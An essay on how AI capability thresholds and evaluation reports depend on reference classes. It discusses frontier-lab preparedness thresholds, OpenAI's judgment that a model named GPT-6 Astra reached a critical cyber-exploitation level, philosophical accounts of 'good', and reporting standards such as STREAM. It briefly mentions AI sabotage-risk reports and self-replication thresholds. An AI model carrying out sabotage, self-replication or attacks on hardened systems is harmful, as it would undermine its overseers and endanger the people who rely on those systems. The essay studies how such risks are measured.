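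OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold refers to "hardened" systems, meaning those with extra defences against attack, but does not specify the date by whose standards a system counts as hardened. If software makers fix more flaws each year, a hardened system in 2028 will be harder to break into than one in 2026, and a model that meets the threshold now might not meet it then. The standard therefore changes with the world's defences, even though it does not mention any class of rival models. This is reasonable for a threshold about harm, as long as the defences have improved on the systems that attackers would actually choose.

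### Why freeze a baseline?

The date in "tools available in 2021" stops the baseline from moving. Suppose that 4% of novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 12% with last year's free AI models and 15% with a new model. The new model adds 11 percentage points to the 2021 rate but only three to last year's. A developer looking for a gain of 10 points would therefore notice the model only with the 2021 baseline. A fixed baseline keeps small gains from accumulating unnoticed, which is how growing risk can come to look normal under a moving one.

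The drawback is that the baseline gets further from the choices people actually have. Nobody today is deciding between a new model and the internet of 2021. Google DeepMind handles this by separating two decisions. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, which captures how far AI has changed things. It then accounts for marginal risk by considering what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

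A frozen baseline also becomes harder to measure. To find out what novices can do with the tools of 2021, testers need novices who use only those tools. Every novice did in 2021, but search engines now show AI-written answers, many web pages contain AI-written text, and a student who has never used a chatbot may have learned from a teacher who uses one. Even if testers keep a control group from using AI during a test, its members still have what they learned with it beforehand.

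In the example above, suppose that a quarter of the control group gets help from AI through ordinary web searches and so does as well as the group with the new model. The control group's success rate is then higher than 4%:

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 15 = 6.75

The measured gain falls from 11 points to 8.25, below the threshold of 10, which makes the model look safer than it is. The gain could also be exaggerated, because people who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than people did in 2021. Testers may not know which effect is larger.

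Old results would help if somebody had tested people on the same tasks in 2021, but evaluators keep replacing tasks as models solve them, and the new tasks have no results from that year. Google DeepMind's condition, "without generative AI", isn't tied to a particular year, so testers can at least approximate it in a new experiment, though what people have already learned causes the same problem.

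OpenAI's researchers are even harder to use as a control group. A researcher hired in 2026 may have no 2024 baseline at the company. Researchers who were there in 2024 now have more experience and probably more computing power, so not all of their extra output comes from AI. Anthropic's second route has a similar problem. Once AI contributes significantly to every new generation of models, no new generation can be used to measure the rate without AI, and the comparison relies on increasingly old data. Someone also has to decide when the contributions became significant.

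The "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement can also require comparing the sizes of different improvements. One way to meet it is to produce an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. Applying this means judging whether an improvement between two much stronger models is as big as the one from o1 to o3, and test scores alone can't establish that.

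### From wording to tests

A threshold written in ordinary language can't be applied until someone chooses the evidence. OpenAI uses scores on particular tests as "indicative" thresholds, and these often introduce another reference class. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which models have to find the mistakes in laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%.

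This line comes from experts, although the High threshold is about novices. If a model finds errors better than most experts do, it could probably help a novice, but the test doesn't measure whether a novice would understand the advice and succeed. For several newer tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the line, and it says such lines are difficult to set.

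The evidence on self-improvement is also indirect. In one test, models try to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. These bugs took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for High. The result shows that Astra can do a large part of one job that researchers do, but it doesn't measure how much more researchers achieve with Astra than they did in 2024.

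In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its precautions wouldn't depend entirely on the assessment. In July it acknowledged that the revised threshold, too, "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind also expects its assessments to often involve some subjective analysis.

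### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a company applying such a threshold. Over less than a month, its statements became more definite:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on the Critical cybersecurity threshold |
|---|---|
| 7 August | it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached it |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" it |
| 1 September | it now believes that Astra meets it |
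| 3 September | it releases Astra with added safeguards |

The first statement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is an easier condition to meet than "meets". Evaluators who think there is a 20% chance that a model is capable enough shouldn't say that it meets the threshold, but they can't rule that out either. Acting at that point lowers the threshold in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal duties, confirms that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold on these grounds, even without direct evidence that they had.

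OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing the Astra activities that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A partial pause fits that rule only if the controls on the remaining work were good enough, which was also OpenAI's judgment to make.

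By September OpenAI had more evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks in a controlled setting. According to the system card, experts supervised these tests but weren't allowed to give the model ideas. Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

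Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests used different targets and conditions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once, whereas Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet.

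The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but "many" and "hardened" aren't defined precisely enough to settle whether Astra meets it. A reader who takes Irregular's "fully hardened targets" as the standard could reasonably doubt that Astra meets the first condition. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that Astra could break into some well-protected systems without guidance, and a company that waited until nobody disputed "many" might wait too long. The decision was probably right as a precaution, though the threshold's wording alone didn't require it.

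### Is some vagueness useful?

A defender of these thresholds can argue that they are vague for a good reason. Anthropic explains that it can't yet describe in advance, in highly specific detail, the tests that will show whether a model has passed a threshold. A company that commits to a number may find that the test was bad or that the number was too high or too low.

Anthropic's first policy required stronger protection for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that the levels of ability it had chosen didn't justify that protection, and it turned the threshold into a prompt for further testing. A rule that classified models only by their score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can build attacks from known flaws, could also be unreliable. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra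 had seen some old flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

The main objection is that the people who make these judgements work for the company that a strict answer would hurt. They may be honest and still find the convenient interpretation more persuasive. Anthropic concedes a related point, that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Astra shows that a company can use its discretion against its commercial interest, at least by delaying a release, but one case doesn't show that companies usually will.

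The argument for flexibility is also stronger for some parts of a threshold than for others. Tests go out of date, which is a reason to leave the choice of tests open, but there is much less reason to leave the user or the baseline open. Anthropic's phrase about 2018–2024 could be read as either of two fairly definite claims. This ambiguity helped nobody, and the company could remove it without committing itself to any test. "Historical rates" could likewise be given a start and an end date, though what counts as "substantially" faster would still be a matter of judgement.

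A developer's discretion over whether a model has crossed a threshold matters most when other duties depend on the decision. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as having crossed its threshold for automated AI research, so the vague phrase here stands for an "enough" claim. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. An outside opinion would be most valuable while this is still in doubt, but at that stage a review happens only if Anthropic chooses to have one or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

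## What if a system belongs to no natural class?

A threshold such as "capable enough to help a novice make a weapon" specifies a task, so readers can understand it without knowing what kind of thing the model is. Most praise of AI models leaves the task out, as when a developer calls its new model good or highly capable. This causes no trouble with many products. People know from the word "toaster" what a toaster should do, but they learn much less from "general-purpose model". One argument in philosophy implies that calling a thing good makes no sense if the thing belongs to no suitable kind.

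### Good burglars and large ants

The argument starts from the philosopher Peter Geach's 1956 article *Good and Evil*, which points out that "red car" splits into two separate facts. One person can see that a distant object is red, a colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. They can't learn that it is a good car this way, because its being good is not a separate fact that the first person could report. Geach concludes that nothing is simply good. A thing is a good knife, a good stomach or a good burglar, and when somebody says only "That's good", the listener has to supply the noun.

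Some nouns, such as Geach's examples "thing" and "event", are too empty to set a standard for what counts as good. Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. The term "AI model" may be nearly as empty.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed Geach's idea in *Normativity* (2008), which NonZeroSum excerpts in *On Goodness and Normativity (Judith Jarvis Thomson)*. A good tennis player who also plays chess may be a bad chess player. That would be impossible if "good tennis player" meant "good, and a tennis player", because the goodness would carry over to chess. Thomson thinks that for some kinds, which she calls goodness-fixing, anyone who knows what the kind is also knows what a good member would be like. "Toaster" is a goodness-fixing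 kind, but "pebble" is not, because someone could know exactly what a pebble is and still have no idea what a good one would be.

"Large" also depends on a noun, but only for a comparison class, while "good" also depends on what the thing has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good* uses the example of a well-made plastic spoon, which someone could call "a good spoon for a piece of plastic" while still thinking that many other spoons are better. "Piece of plastic" supplies the comparison class, and "spoon" specifies the function. Of two ants, the larger ant is also the larger animal, so changing the noun doesn't affect the comparison. But if Sue and Huw both dance and play music, Sue may be the better dancer and Huw the better musician.

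Like "good", "capable" can be qualified by a class of models, as in "capable for a small model", or by a task, as in "capable at translation", but neither phrase specifies both.

### The argument about things without kinds

Wiland (2018), in *The Problem of Evil and the Grammar of Goodness*, applies Geach's idea to God, whom many theologians consider unique. The argument would work equally well for anything else without a kind. Peters (2026), in *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good*, sets it out formally, and in simplified form it runs:

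1. If "good" always needs a noun, then what it means depends on a kind to which the thing belongs.
2. So nobody can sensibly call a thing good if it belongs to no kind.
3. This thing belongs to no kind.
4. So nobody can sensibly call this thing good.

Calling the thing bad would make no more sense than calling it good, because "bad" needs a noun too.

The third step looks false, because everything belongs to some kind. Wiland considers the objection that God belongs to the kind of things that have existed for more than four minutes, and replies that this kind has no standards, so nothing can be a good or bad member of it. But God is also an intelligent being, and an intelligent being can be better or worse at reasoning. Wiland accepts this and claims only that God belongs to no kind whose standards require its members to prevent suffering. People who argue from the world's evils that God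 doesn't exist need such a standard.

An AI model such as GPT-6 Astra similarly belongs to several kinds. It is a thing released in 2026, a kind that has no standards. It is also a language model, a kind that does have a standard, since language models predict text and those with lower perplexity predict it better. But people who ask whether Astra is good almost always want to know whether it is a good general-purpose model, not how well it predicts text, and the standard for general-purpose models is unclear.

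Peters accepts Geach's view but rejects the first step. Geach requires a noun, but Peters argues that the noun need not stand for a kind. Peters draws on *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, in which Rind and Tillinghast define an attributive adjective as one that can't make a complete statement without a noun. "God" is a noun, so "God is good" can mean that God is good in the way proper to God.

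This reply makes the sentence grammatical, but a noun doesn't always supply a standard. As Wiland observes, "a good molecule" puzzles listeners until somebody explains what they need the molecule for. Names don't seem to help either. Geach imagines someone who overhears a conversation about "Seggie" without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a Highland stream, a village or a dog. This person can't follow the conversation, because using a name presupposes some common noun such as "man".

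Peters also describes an account, taken from Thomas Aquinas, of how God could be good without belonging to a kind. On this account, goodness and existence are the same in reality, and a thing's nature limits its goodness to a kind only if that nature is distinct from the thing's existence. Aquinas thought that only God's nature was identical to his existence, so the account can't be extended to software. A tester would have no way to check whether a system is "good in the way proper to Astra", even though the phrase may be grammatical.

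*Might anything be plain good?* (Byrne, 2016) defends the older view that Geach attacked. G. E. Moore thought that some things are plain good, meaning good without being good for something or good as members of a kind. Love and knowledge are common candidates. Critics reply that "good" always depends on the noun in phrases such as "good lawyer", so it can't stand alone in "love is good". Byrne's counterexample is "flat". A flat field is flat for a field but too bumpy for a snooker table. A geometer, however, can call a surface flat and mean that it has no bumps at all. A word can therefore depend on a noun in one position and not in another, so the critics' argument fails, though this doesn't show that anything is plain good.

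Even if some things are plain good, it is hard to see what "plain capable" would mean. "Flat" needs no reference class because flatness has a limit, the absence of all bumps. The matching limit for capability would be the ability to do every possible task. A system that reached it would be capable relative to any class, but no system has come close.

### Looking for a purpose

Users can avoid much of this difficulty by saying what they want the model for. Nothing counts as a hammer unless it can drive in nails, so calling something a hammer already tells us its purpose, but knives have several purposes. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, from the Gifford Lectures, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says that if a carving knife cuts mutton well but not pork, people can call it good in one respect and not in another. They can also divide carving knives into two narrower kinds and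 call it a good mutton knife but not a good pork knife.

A model could likewise be good for translating contracts and poor for translating poems. This is often all a buyer needs to know. But von Wright adds that it would be dogmatic to assume that every such kind divides into a definite number of narrower kinds with one purpose each. With 20 subjects, ten types of task and five languages, a tester would have 1,000 kinds of model to assess, and the list would still omit jobs that users think of later.

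Naming one purpose doesn't fully settle the standard either. Von Wright separates what people want to do from how they want to do it. A sharp knife is better for cutting meat into smooth slices, but sharpness isn't especially useful in a knife for cutting the pages of a book. A person with small hands may also carve better with a smaller handle. Which knife is better for that person is still a matter of fact, and they could be wrong about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Zoltán Szabó similarly argued that the standard for even "good dancer" can vary between conversations. "Good at summarising contracts" doesn't specify whether the summary should be short or complete, or whether its reader is a lawyer.

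People often understand the purpose without anyone naming it. If someone watching Sue at a dance recital says "Sue is good", people take this to mean that she is a good dancer. The remark may be true even if she is not a good human being, because the standard here depends on the activity and not on the kind of thing Sue is.

Thomson gives further examples in which "good" needs no kind, such as "good at doing crossword puzzles" and "good with children". Thomson concludes that a thing has to be good in some respect, but that the respect need not match any kind. This seems a better reply than Peters's to the argument about things without kinds. "Astra is good at finding bugs" makes sense whatever kind of thing Astra is.

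The speaker still has to make clear in what respect something is good, because everything is good in some respect. Thomson remarks that even an apparently useless thing is good for use in a discussion of that claim. At a recital, the audience can see which respect matters. Readers of a press release about "our best model yet" can't see the model doing anything, so a programmer may take it to mean best at code and a novelist best at prose.

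Perhaps being general-purpose is itself a purpose. A pocket multi-tool is good if it does many jobs tolerably well, even though a dedicated tool would do each one better. Similarly, a model must be able to do many kinds of task to count as general-purpose. By von Wright's definition, the kind therefore has a purpose, and a model that did more of those tasks well would be a better member of it.

This partly answers Wiland's argument, but it doesn't determine which tasks count or how much each one matters. Geach concedes a similar difficulty about people, since it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". Pigden's *Geach on 'Good'* begins with Aristotle's question of whether man could have no function when carpenters and shoemakers have theirs. A model built only to detect tumours has a function, as the carpenter does, but a general-purpose model is more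 like Aristotle's man, and people have disagreed about what makes a good man for more than two thousand years.

### Borrowing a class

Once the tasks are clear, the reader may still want to compare the system with a class of performers, and can borrow one, usually humans or current AI models. "Capable for a human" is the wrong phrase because it presupposes that the model is human, but "good as a translator" avoids this problem. Von Wright notes that people often say "good as a" about things that don't belong to the kind they name. For example, a knife with a heavy handle can be good as a hammer.

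Borrowing works best when one category covers both things and has its own standards. Wiland points out that people can sensibly argue about whether Tiger Woods is greater than Michael Jordan, although one played golf and the other basketball, because both are athletes and there are standards for being a great athlete. "Translator" could be such a category for a person and a model. "Intelligent being" is less useful because it leaves open which of the many things intelligent beings do should count.

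Borrowing a class for comparison creates problems. Evaluators must decide which people represent humans, and a class of current models changes with every release. The test may also cover only part of what members of the class can do. A human translator can telephone a client about a missing page, so a model that matches translators on a set of sentences may not be as good as a translator in an office.

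### Models of the same size or cost

Evaluators can group models by the resources they use, as boxing groups competitors by weight. *AILuminate* does something like this when it grades systems against the best ones with fewer than 15 billion parameters. These classes help people with limited budgets, and researchers who want to know whether a model is strong because of its design or because its developer spent more.

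In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate 15 older models on several abilities and average each model's results. They use the ADeLe scale, where higher levels mean harder tasks. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scores 3.68, and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 405 billion, scores 3.73. The DeepSeek model does almost as well with less than 2% of the parameters, so it is very capable for its size.

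But size is only one resource. "Distilled" means that the small model learned from the output of a much larger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1, and the parameter count leaves out the cost of training the larger model. Price can also mislead. If a small model costs $1 per million tokens and needs 20,000 tokens for a task, it costs two cents per task, while a large model that costs $10 per million tokens and needs only 1,000 costs one cent. Whether the two models belong in the same price class can depend on whether the evaluator uses price per token or price per task.

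Resource classes are also a poor basis for safety thresholds. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is no safer for being small. It may be more dangerous than a large model with the same ability, because more people own a computer that can run it.

### One model in many classes

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model belongs to several classes at once, and its rank depends on the class:

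| Class, among the 15 models | Rank of the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| stated size of up to 11 billion parameters | 1st of 5 |
| stated size of up to 14 billion parameters | 2nd of 6 |
| distilled DeepSeek models | 3rd of 4 |
| all models | 7th of 15 |

Philosophers of probability call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, but that nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

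Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Statistics about consumptive Englishmen would be better than either of Venn's figures. But they might still not account for Smith's age, and a narrow enough class would contain only Smith.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects most theories of probability, including many that don't define probability as a frequency. He responds by treating probabilities as relative from the start. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and neither is his chance without qualification. This removes the contradiction, but Smith must still decide which figure to act on.

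The problem applies only partly to rankings. Venn's two statistics conflict because Smith will either benefit or suffer, whereas a buyer can believe all four ranks in the table. Having several ranks is a difficulty only when somebody wants an unqualified verdict, such as whether this is a "leading model".

When a system belongs to no natural class, a developer's press office has a lot of freedom to choose one. Almost any model is first in some class, because the office can keep adding conditions until every stronger model is excluded. Reichenbach's advice to narrow the class would make this worse. A narrow class eventually has too little data to give a useful probability, but a ranking is still definite with only two models. In these data, only one model is a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, so it ranks both first and last in that class.

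When people use test results to predict success on a particular task, they face Venn's problem in full. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 40% of questions in Swahili. A lawyer in Dar es Salaam wants to ask it a legal question in Swahili. If such questions are a small part of each group, any success rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the two figures. The lawyer needs results for legal questions in Swahili, or a tested method of predicting them from what the question requires.

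### Giving up the single verdict

Evaluators can also publish a profile with a separate result for each ability, instead of judging whether a model is good overall. The profile can show that a model is strong in logic and weak in comprehension without anyone deciding how much each ability should count. A hospital that has set a minimum for each ability can compare the profile with those minimums without calculating an average.

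A profile still depends on which abilities someone chooses to include. Burden and colleagues start with a list of 14, based partly on research into human intelligence, and keep four. They leave out planning, visual processing and memory, among others, so a model that retains nothing between conversations could still have an excellent profile. They accept that a different selection may be defensible.

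Profiles are also awkward for anyone who must give a yes-or-no answer that applies to everyone. Legislators, for example, have to specify which models a legal duty covers, and that definition might give general-purpose models the class they seem to lack.

### Does the law supply a class?

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital adds that a model with at least a billion parameters should count if it was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without people labelling the examples.

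This gives regulators a class of models to which certain duties apply, but the class is poor for comparisons. It sets conditions for membership but no standard for a good member. It is also very broad. Two of Burden and colleagues' models with at least a billion parameters have average abilities of 1.61 and 4.40, so "capable for a general-purpose model" would give a reader little information.

The definition also contains the word "competently", so a regulator has to decide how well a model must perform to count as competent. It can't use the class to set that standard, because it needs the standard to tell which models belong to the class.

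Burden and colleagues propose a way to apply the definition. They first exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. They then measure four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. As in ADeLe, a model's level is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. When they measure one ability, they leave out items that demand a higher level of another. Otherwise, a model could get a low mark for arithmetic because it couldn't understand a difficult text.

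On their account, a model is general if it performs competently and consistently across these abilities. That requires a rule for combining the four levels, and the choice of rule can matter. Take an invented model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and a required level of 4:

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic mean | 4.0 | yes |
| geometric mean | 3.3 | no |
| harmonic mean | 2.5 | no |
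| at least three of the four abilities reach 4 | three do | yes |
| all four abilities reach 4 | three do | no |

The geometric and harmonic means penalise a weak ability more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. Burden and colleagues suggest them for regulators who want to be more cautious about applying the label, with requiring three abilities out of four as a possible compromise. Among the real models, the three means mostly differ by less than 0.1, because those models' abilities are fairly even. The required level makes a much bigger difference. Using the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one, OpenAI's o1, at 4.5.

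Burden and colleagues leave the final number to the authorities, but they say that 4.0 seems to fit what users and experts intuitively consider general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at that level, but in their table it averages 3.90 and would just miss. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters would qualify with 4.13. A regulator could lower the threshold to 3.9, but it would then be choosing the number to fit a judgement that people had already made about GPT-4o. The measurements would help the regulator treat other models consistently with that judgement, but they wouldn't justify it.

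Burden and colleagues want to give "competently" a meaning of its own by calibrating the levels against people, much as Romero and colleagues do, so that a tenth as many people succeed at each further level. On such a scale, a model at level 4 would solve half of the items that only one person in 10,000 can solve. Most people would call that more than competent. The levels in their demonstration aren't yet calibrated this way, so a required level of 4.0 can't be carried over directly to the calibrated scale. They also mention a human-normed score of 50% as a possible requirement, which sounds closer to ordinary competence. With either requirement, the standard for the legal class would come from a class of people, which a regulator would have to choose.

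Tools can also change whether a model counts as general-purpose, so Burden and colleagues want regulators to choose one set of tools in advance and give it to every model. Otherwise a model could qualify in one company's software and not in another's.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a simpler test. They take it as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and can generate text, speech, images or video. This is mostly a resource class, and developers can apply it without testing four abilities. But the guidelines allow exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the class even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. In such cases the regulator still has to judge how wide a range of tasks is enough.

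## What should an evaluation report state?

An evaluator can report enough about the tasks, the system and the comparisons for readers to apply a reference class of their own, rather than having to decide which class a general-purpose model belongs to before publishing its results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what this involves for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and suggests that its approach would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, such as cybersecurity.

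### What STREAM requires

The standard has 28 criteria, including whether the report gives the number of test questions and how long staff had to consider the results before release. A reviewer gives one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The designers consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all of them. The information must be in the developer's own report, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

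If a report compares the model with people, it must state who the people were and what they scored, with a measure of uncertainty. It must also state any important difference between their test and the model's, how much time they had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them. Experts who are rushed or bored get low scores, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

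A report without a human baseline must explain why. A baseline may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe to obtain, or it may be uninformative, for example because weaker models already score far above experts. The developer must then provide another way to interpret the score. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can compare it with a stronger one. Developers can also ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them. They must justify the substitute and describe the main uncertainties. The designers warn that comparisons with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a worrying level of ability goes unnoticed because the reference models keep getting stronger.

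STREAM also requires developers to explain how a result relates to a threshold. They must say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In STREAM's example, novices average 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping somebody in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level ability. But a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has this ability, and the developer would need to do more tests.

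The developer must also say what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. A report could satisfy all 28 criteria and still describe a badly designed benchmark, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the bad design.

### How published reports compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example questions and exact testing conditions. The sample is small, and all three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so other reviewers might have been more lenient.

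AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes the conclusions more. OpenAI wrote that its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind. OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra is clearer in at least one case, because it explains how the company set the threshold for a biology test.

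### What NIST's draft asks about comparisons

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies comparability and getting the best performance out of each model as two of the draft's principles for designing a test. These principles can conflict. If testers give every model the same prompt and tools, the scores are easier to compare but may understate the ability of a model that works better with different ones. If they adjust the setup for each model, part of any gap in scores may come from how much effort they put into each. A report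 that ranks models should therefore state which approach the testers took.

The draft also asks evaluators to document their settings, analyse uncertainty and qualify their claims. It suggests they consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. Item results are especially useful when a model has no obvious reference class, because readers can compare models on the items that resemble their own work.

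The Princeton University researchers want reports to cover reliability too, including whether a system gives the same result when it repeats a task or when someone rewords the instructions. In over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from 2024 and 2025, they found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy had risen steadily. Newer models may differ. The researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for work that a person checks but not for work it does alone, so a claim about the agent should specify which use it covers.

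### Matching a profile to a job

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to connect test results to the work people do. They began with 18 mental abilities, such as planning and working memory. Two language models rated how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark items required, following written rubrics like those in ADeLe. The researchers dropped two abilities for which the models' ratings didn't agree and merged the rest into eight groups. They then estimated the ability levels of six Google and OpenAI systems, based on which items each system got right and wrong.

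They also surveyed employees in fields such as warehousing, programming and customer service, and kept 410 of the 539 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. These points became weights, w, which the researchers combined with a system's levels, c, to measure its suitability, S:

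log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Suppose a system has a level of 5 for language and 2 for planning. It scores 4.4 on an activity weighted 80% language and 20% planning, but 2.6 if the weights are reversed. Its unweighted average is 3.5 for both activities.

The weights made little difference to the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. Most activities drew on similar abilities, and all six systems had similarly shaped profiles, with high levels for knowledge and language and low levels for planning and reasoning about objects. A company that only wanted to pick the best of the six could have used a single score.

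The profile is more useful for explaining why the systems fail. They averaged 59% on items that required factual knowledge and 57% on items that required planning. These figures are close because nearly every item required both. But in the profile, their average level was 5.6 for knowledge and 2.0 for planning. A manager seeing this might let a system look up information and leave the planning to a person. However, the levels come from separate rubrics, and Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 means the same for two different abilities. Comparing two systems on the same ability is safer. On planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37.

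A larger limitation is that employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it their work required. Prunty and colleagues compare an ability level to the height a high jumper can clear, which predicts success better than the share of past jumps the athlete cleared. In that comparison, the employees did not say how high the bar was. The results can therefore suggest which system to try first, but not whether any system is good enough. The benchmarks were also mostly text, and the researchers tested the models without the tools that agents normally use.

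### A complete entry for an invented model

The table below compares a full report entry with the kind of sentence common in announcements: "Larch 4 scores 72% on LabFix, ahead of the typical frontier model." Larch 4, LabFix and all the figures are invented.

| | One-line version | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | LabFix | 100 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 2,400; each asks for the error in a harmless laboratory procedure; no hands-on work |
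| System | Larch 4 | Larch 4, version of 14 September 2026, without safeguards; web search; up to 200,000 tokens per task; one attempt |
| Score | 72% | 72 of 100; 95% interval for the whole pool, 63% to 81%; four repeat runs on the same tasks gave 70, 71, 73 and 74 |
| Novices | not stated | 30 biology students, May 2026; same 100 tasks, eight hours, web search but no AI; mean 40 (95% interval 35 to 45) |
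| Specialists | not stated | 20 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, May 2026; same conditions as the novices; mean 81 (95% interval 76 to 86) |
| Current models | "typical frontier model" | all 11 models that met a published rule on 1 September 2026; same tasks, prompt and tools as Larch 4; median 65, best 90 |
| Threshold | not stated | extra security if the first run scores 70 or more; set by the developer in March 2026 on the advice of eight outside biologists |
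| Verdict | not stated | threshold met, so extra security is required |
| Would another class change it? | not stated | yes; the model would also meet a threshold at the novices' mean or the median model's score, but not at the specialists' mean or the best model's score |

The one-line version is true, since 72 is more than 65, but it omits that specialists do better, that another model solves 90 of the tasks, and that the developer now has to add security. With the full entry, a reader who would have preferred the specialists' mean as the threshold can ask the developer to defend choosing 70.

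### Flattering classes

Developers can fill in every row and still choose reference classes that make their model look good. Larch 4's developer, for example, could have left out the specialists and the best model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites earlier findings that companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors.

It is best to fix the reference classes before testing, register them with an outsider and publish the result for every class. For a class of AI models, the developer should register a rule for membership, such as "every model on public sale on 1 September", so that it can't quietly drop a strong rival later. A developer could still register a weak class, since it usually has some idea how good its model is. Using the same classes for each new model would help prevent this, as would letting an outside evaluator choose them.

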